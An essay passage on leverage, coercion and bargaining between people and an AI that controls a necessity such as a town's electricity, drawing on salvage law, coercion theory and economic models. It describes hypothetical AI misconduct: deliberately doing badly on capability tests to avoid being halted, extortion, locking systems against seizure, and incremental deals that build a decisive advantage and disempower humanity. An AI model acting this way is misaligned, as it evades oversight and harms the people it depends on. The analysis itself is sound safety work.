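Most salvors now avoid that haggling by using a standard contract, Lloyd's Open Form, which leaves the price to an arbitrator in London after the rescue. When the parties do set a price themselves, Article 7 of the 1989 Salvage Convention lets a court change or cancel the terms if they are inequitable and were agreed under undue influence or the influence of danger, or if the payment is far too large or too small for the service. Nobody has to prove that the rescuer behaved improperly. Lennox-King notes that the first ground can apply even if the rescuer didn't know about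 the danger.

The town couldn't rely on salvage law in court, because its power station is on land, where English judges generally enforce harsh bargains. Denning's example was a homeless man who agrees to a high rent to get a roof over his head. He proposed a general principle against exploiting unequal bargaining power, but the other two judges in *Bundy* decided the case on narrower grounds, and the House of Lords later rejected the principle. A legislature could still use salvage law as a model.

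### Five proposals

The table applies the three accounts and the salvage rule to an AI, or its owner, that controls a necessity. In every case, the buyers have no other source they can afford, and a high price is one far above the supplier's costs plus a reasonable reward for its risks.

| Proposal | Wertheimer: is it coercive? | Olsaretti: is accepting voluntary? | Pettit: is there domination? | If the salvage rule applied |
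|---|---|---|---|---|
| A high price for a new cure | Only if the seller owes patients the cure | No | Yes, if the seller can turn patients away at will | A lower price that still rewards discovery |
| A high price for energy the AI has bought up | Yes, if buyers had a right to energy on fair terms | No | Yes | A fair price |
| New terms after the town closed its plant | Only if the supplier owes the town further supply | No | Yes, since the plant closed | A fair price if the new one is exorbitant |
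| Supply in return for political authority | Probably | No | Yes, and accepting makes it worse | Payment in money only |
| Silence, with supply continuing but revocable at any time | No, because nobody has proposed anything | No, if the town buys only for lack of an alternative | Yes | No change |

Salvage law, if applied to a new cure, would conflict with Nozick's view of the medical researcher. A passing tug, like the researcher, gives people an option they wouldn't otherwise have had, but courts still limit what the tug can charge. The reward for a cure would have to be large, though, because it would also have to cover the cost of failed research.

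On Wertheimer's account, the energy case is more objectionable than the cure case, because people could have used that energy if the AI had not bought it. Olsaretti's account doesn't distinguish between the two, because a patient who needs a drug and a hospital that needs power are equally short of acceptable alternatives, however the seller came to own what they need.

Much depends on whether the town can afford emergency power at $90 million. If it can, accepting the AI's price of $88 million may be voluntary, and a judge following *The Wellington* might leave that price alone. That rule would offer weak protection, because it would let the emergency supplier's high price justify the AI's. Under a better rule, the judge would consider whether the alternative was reasonably priced.

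The demand for political authority is hard to call coercive on a strict reading of Wertheimer. If the supplier owes the town no electricity, refusing to sell wrongs nobody, and asking for votes instead of money does not seem to change that. The philosopher Joel Feinberg discussed a similar case, in which a millionaire offers to pay for the treatment a woman's child needs if she becomes his mistress. Feinberg called the offer coercive even though it adds to her options, while Wertheimer thought the answer depended on the baseline.

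The comparison with blackmail suggests that a supplier can have a duty not to use its power over supply for a particular purpose, even if it has no duty to supply. Buying control of a government seems to be one such purpose, because the councillors would be selling something that belongs to the voters. The purchase would also make every later bargain worse for the town, since the supplier could use its new authority to stop the town from building another plant.

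The accounts differ most when the supplier makes no threat. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* points out that most philosophical work since a 1969 essay by Nozick has explained coercion by how a threat changes the victim's situation. Such accounts don't apply if nobody makes a threat. Pettit looks at the power the supplier already has, so he can object before it threatens anyone. Foreign users of American AI models are in roughly this position, since the US government restored access in June but kept the power to withdraw it.

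### Enforcing the deal and blaming the seller

Olsaretti's test is about the buyer's situation and reasons, so it bears mainly on whether to hold the buyer to the deal. Wertheimer's is largely about whether the seller is threatening to do something wrong, so it is the better guide to whether the seller is to blame. The two tests can give different answers. A surgeon who charges a dying patient the usual fee has done nothing wrong, even though the patient had no acceptable alternative.

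Making every involuntary deal unenforceable would be a mistake. Surgeons, tugs and power companies would have no assurance of payment from the people who needed them most, and some would stop serving those people. The salvage approach is better, because a court would make the town pay a fair price for the electricity it had used, but not the price it had agreed to in desperation.

The town could write something like Lloyd's Open Form into its first contract. If the two sides couldn't agree at renewal, the supplier would keep the power on and an arbitrator would set the price afterwards. The supplier could no longer use the approaching blackout to get better terms. This depends on the supplier wanting the money and obeying the arbitrator, as salvors generally do.

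A company that charges a desperate buyer a high price isn't necessarily to blame, since it might have high costs or have honestly misjudged the risk. It deserves much more blame if it hid a cheaper alternative, let reserves run down before renewal, or persuaded the town to close its plant so that it could exploit the town later. The 1989 salvage convention is a useful precedent here too, because it lets a court reduce or refuse the reward of a rescuer whose own fault made the rescue necessary.

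If the AI is a tool, the blame falls on the people who own or run it. An owner who told it only to maximise profit, and didn't check how it did so, couldn't escape blame by saying the software chose the terms. If the AI has its own goals, people may disagree about whether blaming it makes sense. A court applying a rule like Article 7 wouldn't have to settle that before changing the price, because it can correct unfair terms without finding that anyone meant to exploit the buyer.

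A court could not fix the silent case this way, because there is no unfair price to correct and perhaps nobody to blame. The town needs to limit the supplier's power to stop supplying it, for example by requiring notice. If building another plant takes four years, a licence could require four years' warning before the supplier leaves or changes its terms. The supplier could still leave, but the town would have time to replace it first.

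## What leverage would people have over an AI that no longer needs them?

A licence that requires four years' notice protects the town only while the supplier has a reason to obey it. If an AI with its own goals could mine its own metals, make its own chips and repair its own machines, people would have little left to offer it.

Mohseni and Thompson have each modelled how people would fare alongside an AI that doesn't care about them. Mohseni is pessimistic and Thompson is fairly optimistic, mainly because the AI in Thompson's main cases wants something that people produce.

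### How much would an uncaring AI give up?

In Mohseni's model, people and the AI divide a fixed stock of resources. People get a share x and the AI keeps the rest. People's payoff is

1 − e^(−sx)

where s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, which gives a payoff of about 0.63. AI raises s, so people can reach the same payoff with less. They need a share of 1/s. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, people are as well off as before with a tenth of them.

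The AI's side depends on its independence, θ. Suppose it could produce 100 units of whatever it wants if it had all the resources and people's full cooperation. Without people, it would produce 100θ. If it gives people a share x and they cooperate, it produces 100(1 − x). An AI that cares nothing for people will therefore agree only if

1 − x > θ, or x < 1 − θ

People need a tenth of what the AI produces with their help, so exchange can keep them as well off as before until the AI can produce 90 percent of that output alone. This assumes that a tenth is also enough to keep human workers and institutions functioning. The limit doesn't depend on the AI's overall capability. If it could produce 1,000 units with human help instead of 100, the limit would be 900 units alone, which is still 90 percent.

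People may also be able to damage the AI if talks fail. If they could destroy a fraction γ of its full output, it would accept any x below 1 − θ + γ.

| Output the AI can produce alone | Most it would give for people's cooperation | Damage people must be able to do to stay as well off as before |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | None |
| 90% | 10% | Slightly more than none |
| 95% | 5% | More than 5% of its full output |
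| 100% | Nothing | More than 10% of its full output |

The threat of doing damage gives people less leverage as the AI grows, unless their weapons improve at the same rate. If people could destroy 20 units of output, an AI producing 100 units would lose 20 percent, which is a large share, but an AI producing 1,000 would lose only 2 percent. A peace that depended only on such threats would also be uneasy, because the AI would be better off if people didn't exist.

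Economic growth helps people more than the table suggests. If AI made resources a hundred times as productive, people would need only 1 percent of them, and exchange could work until the AI was 99 percent independent. Mohseni agrees that growth shrinks the share of resources needed to support people, but points out that an AI with no use for people and no concern for them has no reason to give up even a small share. There is also a physical limit to how far technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person needs.

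### Who would have the leverage?

An AI that is less than 90 percent independent could leave people as well off as before, but it might not. Mohseni divides the gains with a version of Nash's bargaining rule that favours whichever side bargains better. As the AI's advantage grows, people end up with either what they would have if talks failed or the least that keeps them working, whichever is larger.

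Suppose people need only 5 percent of resources to keep working, and would lose half their old payoff if talks failed. If s is 10, an AI that bargained perfectly would give them just that 5 percent, for a payoff of about 0.39. That is nearly 40 percent below their payoff before AI, even if the AI could produce nothing without them.

Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. In 62 percent of them, some division of resources would have left both sides better off than without each other. People got such a deal from an uncaring AI in only 37 percent. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and aren't probabilities, but the gap shows how much bargaining power can matter.

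Competition between AIs would help people up to a point. If several AIs wanted to work with people, they would bid the human share up to 1 − θ, the whole value of people's cooperation, but no higher. That value falls to zero as the AIs become independent of people. Copies of one model might not bid against each other at all.

Competition between people would weaken their leverage over the AI. If any of several similar groups can supply an input the AI needs, they will undercut one another until none earns more than it would without a deal, however badly the AI needs the input. Only a person or coalition that controls a chokepoint profits from the AI's dependence.

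An AI's need for chips gives leverage to the firms and governments that control chips, but not to the patients in the town's hospital. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of the population controls what the AI depends on. This elite stays above its old standard of living until the AI is 92 percent independent, even if the AI cares about nobody. For the other 95 percent to do the same, the AI must care about them a great deal when it is only half independent. That result assumes that the majority bargain less well and have more to lose from a conflict. With the elite's bargaining strength, they would need no such care at that stage. Most people's position would depend partly on whether the chip owners bargained for everyone or just for themselves.

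### Promises made early

People might try to get a promise from the AI while it still needs them. Mohseni considers a two-period version in which people can stop the AI's development after the first period. If they expect a much stronger AI to offer worse terms later, they will stop development, even when continuing could have made both sides better off. In the worked example, people facing an uncaring AI stopped its development at a loss to both sides in 65 percent of the later situations considered.

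A binding promise would prevent this waste, but someone has to enforce it later against an AI that may by then be able to outwit them. The bonds and deposits that protect a town from its supplier have a similar weakness. Mohseni recommends building commitment devices now, because their terms also have to be negotiated, and people's bargaining position gets worse the longer they wait.

People also have to know when to halt an AI. If they would halt any AI that looked too capable, a capable AI has a reason to do badly on tests on purpose, even if it means well, as long as it would rather continue than be halted. Mohseni suggests that people shouldn't base this decision on measured capability alone, and should also track how much of the labour, chips and power that AI uses still has to come from them.

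Once people have no leverage, an AI will leave them as well off as before only if it cares about them. That care also has to survive competition between versions of the AI. Suppose well-meaning versions leave a tenth of their resources to people, selfish ones leave nothing, and whichever kind keeps more spreads faster. The selfish versions will take over unless penalties take more than a tenth of their resources on average. If monitors catch half of the selfish versions and confiscate 30 percent of what those versions have, the average loss is 15 percent and the well-meaning versions spread faster. If monitors catch only a quarter, the average loss is 7.5 percent and the selfish versions spread faster.

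### An AI that wants zinc

Thompson imagines a superintelligence that wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. It doesn't care about their welfare and will trade for the zinc or steal it, whichever is cheaper. Thompson then removes people's protections from the scenario in four steps.

At first, people can still punish theft through their governments, and they will if punishing it costs less than leaving it unpunished. If a theft costs them $10 million and punishing it costs $4 million, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc instead. If punishing it would cost $15 million, the AI expects no punishment and steals the zinc.

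In the next case, the AI is too strong to punish, but people can move some of their production to the territory of a rival AI. A local AI that takes everything will drive its producers away, so it may take a little less than everything each year to keep them. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". This market stops working if the AIs collude, which is a worry if they are copies of one system.

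People then lose the option of leaving. The AI is now a monopolist, and can either take everything at once or tax people lightly enough that they keep producing. Let S be what it gets by taking everything in the first year, s what it gets in each later year from people who have lost their reason to work, and T the yearly tax. If a gain next year is worth δ times as much to the AI as the same gain today, it will tax people when

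δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose S is 100 tonnes of zinc, s is 10 and T is 40. The AI will tax if δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. At a δ of 0.9, taxing is worth 40/(1 − 0.9) = 400 tonnes in today's terms and stealing is worth 100 + 90 = 190. At a δ of 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and stealing is worth 110, so the AI steals.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and doesn't age. But patience protects people only if the AI expects to go on needing them. With the same figures and no discounting, taxing for N years yields 40N tonnes and stealing yields 90 + 10N, so taxing is better for the AI only if it will need human zinc for more than three years. An AI that planned to open its own automated mines in two years would take everything now, however patient it was.

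In the last case, the AI gets only one chance to take zinc, so it has no reason to preserve future production. People respond by mining only what they need for themselves. There is then almost nothing to steal, and the AI has to pay in advance if it wants more. It will pay if β ≥ I/E, where E is what trade is worth to it, I is what it would get by ignoring people, and β is the fraction of a gain's value that it still counts when it has to wait for that gain. If trade is worth 100 and ignoring people is worth 80, β has to be at least 0.8. Otherwise the AI ignores people, and they continue to live at subsistence level.

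Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. On this account, even an AI that enslaved people would feed them and look after their health if that raised their output. But avoiding the worst outcome is a low standard, because a monopolist could tax away most of what people produce without destroying them. They would still be much worse off than they were before AI, which is the comparison Mohseni's model measures.

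Thompson's case also reverses the problem of an AI that controls a necessity, because people have the zinc and can withhold it, whereas in the town the supplier withholds the resource. Their threat to mine only enough for themselves works because they can survive on their own while they wait. They couldn't survive that way if the AI supplied their food or electricity.

Both sides might have something to withhold. Suppose the AI has six months of zinc in store and the hospital has three days of diesel. The miners can stop work, but the AI can outlast them. Cutting off the miners' power wouldn't have to interrupt the AI's zinc supply either, because it could cut power to their homes and keep it on at the mine.

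Thompson says little about an AI that needs nothing from people. He suggests that it would have no reason to steal, and that people might pay it to stop any accidental harm, such as pollution. They would want to pay more if the harm were greater, but they could pay only if they had something the AI wanted.

### Would it still trade with people?

The most familiar reason for optimism is comparative advantage, the idea that it can pay to hire someone who is worse than you at everything. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noah Smith, 2024) used it to argue that people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI could do all of them better. In its example, a certain amount of computing power can do $1,000 worth of work in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 worth as an engineer, while a human doctor does $200 worth. Using the AI as an engineer and hiring the human doctor produces the most value,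 $2,200 in total.

This works because computing power is scarce and people don't need it to live. But people and AI both need energy. Suppose the food and fuel that support the doctor for an hour could instead run AI that produced $500 worth of work. The doctor's $200 would no longer cover their cost. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise wrote that people would then "have a comparative advantage only in theory".

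Smith makes this exception himself. Horses were still good at pulling things after cars arrived, but they took up city land and human effort that had become more valuable for other purposes. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he gave more weight to the danger that AI would use up the land and energy people need, and called for limits on data centres. But he thinks the shortage may never come, because turning energy into computing power is expensive and difficult. By one rule of thumb, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years.

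If an AI no longer needed people, they could be outbid for a necessity even though no one refused to sell it to them. Smith mentions that growing cash crops for distant buyers probably worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century. Laws on refusal to deal would not help, because the seller would sell to anyone who could match the price.

Mohseni adds that comparative advantage may keep people employed without keeping them well off. If human work raised the AI's output by 3 percent, the AI would hire people but pay them no more than 3 percent of resources. People who needed 10 percent would have jobs but still be poorer than before.

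Others hope that law could prevent conflict between people and AIs. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) notes that an AI is now legally its developer's property. It argues that a developer has strong reason to switch off an AI with the wrong goals, which gives the AI strong reason to attack first. Threatening the AI with legal penalties would do little, since it already expects to be switched off. The paper instead proposes giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue, so that people and AIs could both gain from trade.

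In Salib and Goldstein's illustration, attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 5,000 points and ends the game, while each round of trade is worth 3 points to each side. After 1,667 rounds, trade has earned more than an attack would have. They leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. But if either side discounts the future heavily enough, no number of rounds is enough. With a discount factor of δ per round, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If a round is a day, each side has to discount the future by less than about 20 percent a year, which seems achievable. If a round is a year, the limit is about 0.06 percent a year, and almost nobody is that patient.

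The three points would also weaken as the AI became more independent. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and set aside AIs so powerful that they need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. They also accept the energy exception, writing that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power production and "let humans starve in the dark". Their proposal is for the long period they expect before AIs become that powerful, when AI is roughly as capable as people or somewhat more so.

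Property rights would give an AI more control over necessities, but they would also give people some leverage over it. If an AI owned a town's power station, the police would protect its refusal to sell electricity. But the town could then sue the AI itself, and a court could take its property.

Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, supports similar rights and thinks most AIs with unusual goals would have no compelling reason to harm people under good laws. An AI of roughly human ability that wanted paperclips would do better to earn money and buy them than to steal them and risk being switched off. One reader replied that an AI might instead offer not to release a pandemic if people doubled its wealth. Both sides would prefer that deal to the pandemic, but it would still be extortion, and the AI could soon make the same offer again.

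Barnett's argument is convincing for an AI that the law can punish, but a different version is more helpful for one that the law can't reach. Holdup is a way of getting something from people, so an AI that wanted nothing from them would have no reason to try it. It wouldn't demand $88 million from the town or control of its council. The town would worry instead that the AI might stop supplying it through lack of interest, or might want the land and energy for itself.

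People might then hope to live on what they own, as pensioners do. Mohseni reports the economist Robin Hanson's argument that people could retire comfortably if they and the AIs accepted the same laws. But people's share of total wealth could still shrink. Suppose people and AIs each start with half of all wealth, and people's investments grow by 5 percent a year while the AIs' grow by 10. After fifty years, people would be more than eleven times as rich as before but would own only about 9 percent of all wealth. They could buy far more of the goods that had become cheaper, but they might struggle to afford land, because its supply is fixed and its price would depend on what the AIs were willing to pay.

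### Can a refusal hold without force?

If an AI that supplies a town's electricity refuses to sell it, the town may decide to seize the nearby power station to avoid a blackout.

Normally the police would stop this. As Salib and Goldstein point out, the law enforces owners' rights against anyone who interferes. The supplier therefore doesn't need its own guards. An AI that could generate electricity without human help would still depend on people if it relied on human police to keep the town out. If the government took the town's side, the AI could quickly lose the station.

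Governments have often taken control of resources they needed badly enough. Gazprom owned the nearly empty gas storage site at Rehden through a German subsidiary. In April 2022 the German government put a regulator in charge of the subsidiary, and it later nationalised the company. The site filled up before winter. But Russia retaliated by cutting off gas to the seized company, and Germany couldn't seize the gas fields because they were in Russia.

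A government may also lack the legal power to seize an essential resource. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do it. Truman had left the companies' own managers in charge of the mills, since the government had nobody else to run them.

When Iran nationalised its British-run oil industry in 1951, the British technicians left and Britain organised a boycott of Iranian oil. Production fell by more than 90 percent. Iranian engineers kept part of the Abadan refinery working, so the loss of buyers and tankers probably did more damage than the loss of expertise. In 1953 a coup backed by Britain and the United States removed the prime minister who had led the nationalisation.

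Owners can also exaggerate how much they are needed. Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in July 1956, and most of the foreign pilots who guided ships through it walked out that September. Many people in Britain and France expected traffic to stop, but Egyptian pilots and new recruits from abroad kept the ships moving. Britain, France and Israel then invaded. Egypt could run the canal without the pilots who had left, but it kept control mainly because pressure from the United States made Britain and France withdraw.

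A town can put a rough value on the threat of seizure. Suppose it has an even chance of getting the seized station to run. If it succeeds, the electricity costs $40 million a year to produce. If it fails, the town buys emergency power for $90 million. Compensating the supplier costs $10 million a year either way. On average, seizure would cost

½ × 40 + ½ × 90 + 10 = $75 million a year

A supplier that asks for more than $75 million gives the town a reason to seize the station. If the town were certain it could run the station, the limit would fall to $50 million. If only the supplier's AI could run it, seizure would cost $100 million and the threat would be worthless. Manual controls, maintenance records and a trained crew are useful even if the town never seizes anything, because they lower the price the supplier can demand.

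An AI could make its knowledge harder to replace than the Suez pilots' was. It could lock the station's software the moment the police arrived, whereas the pilots took weeks to leave. ASML can reportedly disable its chipmaking machines remotely if China invades Taiwan. But the town could turn to a different AI, which might learn an unfamiliar grid much faster than a human crew could. Hiding the records would protect the first AI only until somebody worked out how to run the station without them.

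The supplier could also defend the station with armed machines or by threatening to wreck it. Salib and Goldstein mention that people might set up a "dead hand", a system that would destroy resources an AI wanted if the AI took over. The AI could do the same to a power station, which would deter a town that needed the station intact, though a town that had already lost its electricity would have less to fear.

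The most worrying case is that the state can no longer act on the town's behalf. A government that wants to seize a power station needs people to send. If AI had replaced most of its police and soldiers, and the same system ran both the police and the grid, the order to seize the station would go to the system that was withholding the power. Keeping the police and the grid under separate control, with people still working in at least one of them, may do more to limit an AI supplier than any rule about prices.

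### When would control of a necessity be decisive?

A decisive strategic advantage is the power to get one's way against everyone else combined. It takes far more than control of one town's electricity. Russia, China and the United States have controlled things that others badly needed, and in each case the others could buy elsewhere, retaliate or wait.

People's leverage would depend mostly on how long they could manage without what the AI controlled. Suppose an AI controlled half the world's food production and people had four months of food in store. With the other half still arriving, the stores would last eight months, or longer with rationing. That is enough time to grow another crop in many places and to seize many of the AI's farms. An AI that controlled all the world's electricity would be in a far stronger position, because hospitals and water pumps would start to fail within days.

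Even then, the advantage would be decisive only if the AI could hold the power stations, or make them useless to anyone who took them, while the whole world tried to retake them. It would also have to survive whatever people did to its chips, cables and data centres. In Mohseni's terms, it would need both high independence and a low cost of conflict. An AI that depended on human chip factories could cause terrible harm by cutting off the power, but doing so would also destroy its own supply of chips. People facing death would also take greater risks than a town in a dispute over its electricity bill.

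But the supplier might never have to face everyone at once. It could cut off one town and keep supplying the other forty-nine at a good price, and those towns might prefer not to get involved. It could ask the isolated town for something other than money, such as land for a data centre, the contract to run its police or control of its water. Each deal would be better for the town than a blackout, but would make the supplier a little harder to resist the next time. After enough of these deals, the supplier could have a decisive advantage without having won an open conflict.

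Such a process could end in what Sienicki and Sienicki call permanent human disempowerment, which by their definition can happen even if people stay alive and prosperous. A supplier that had reached that point could keep selling cheap electricity, since it would no longer need to threaten anyone with a power cut.
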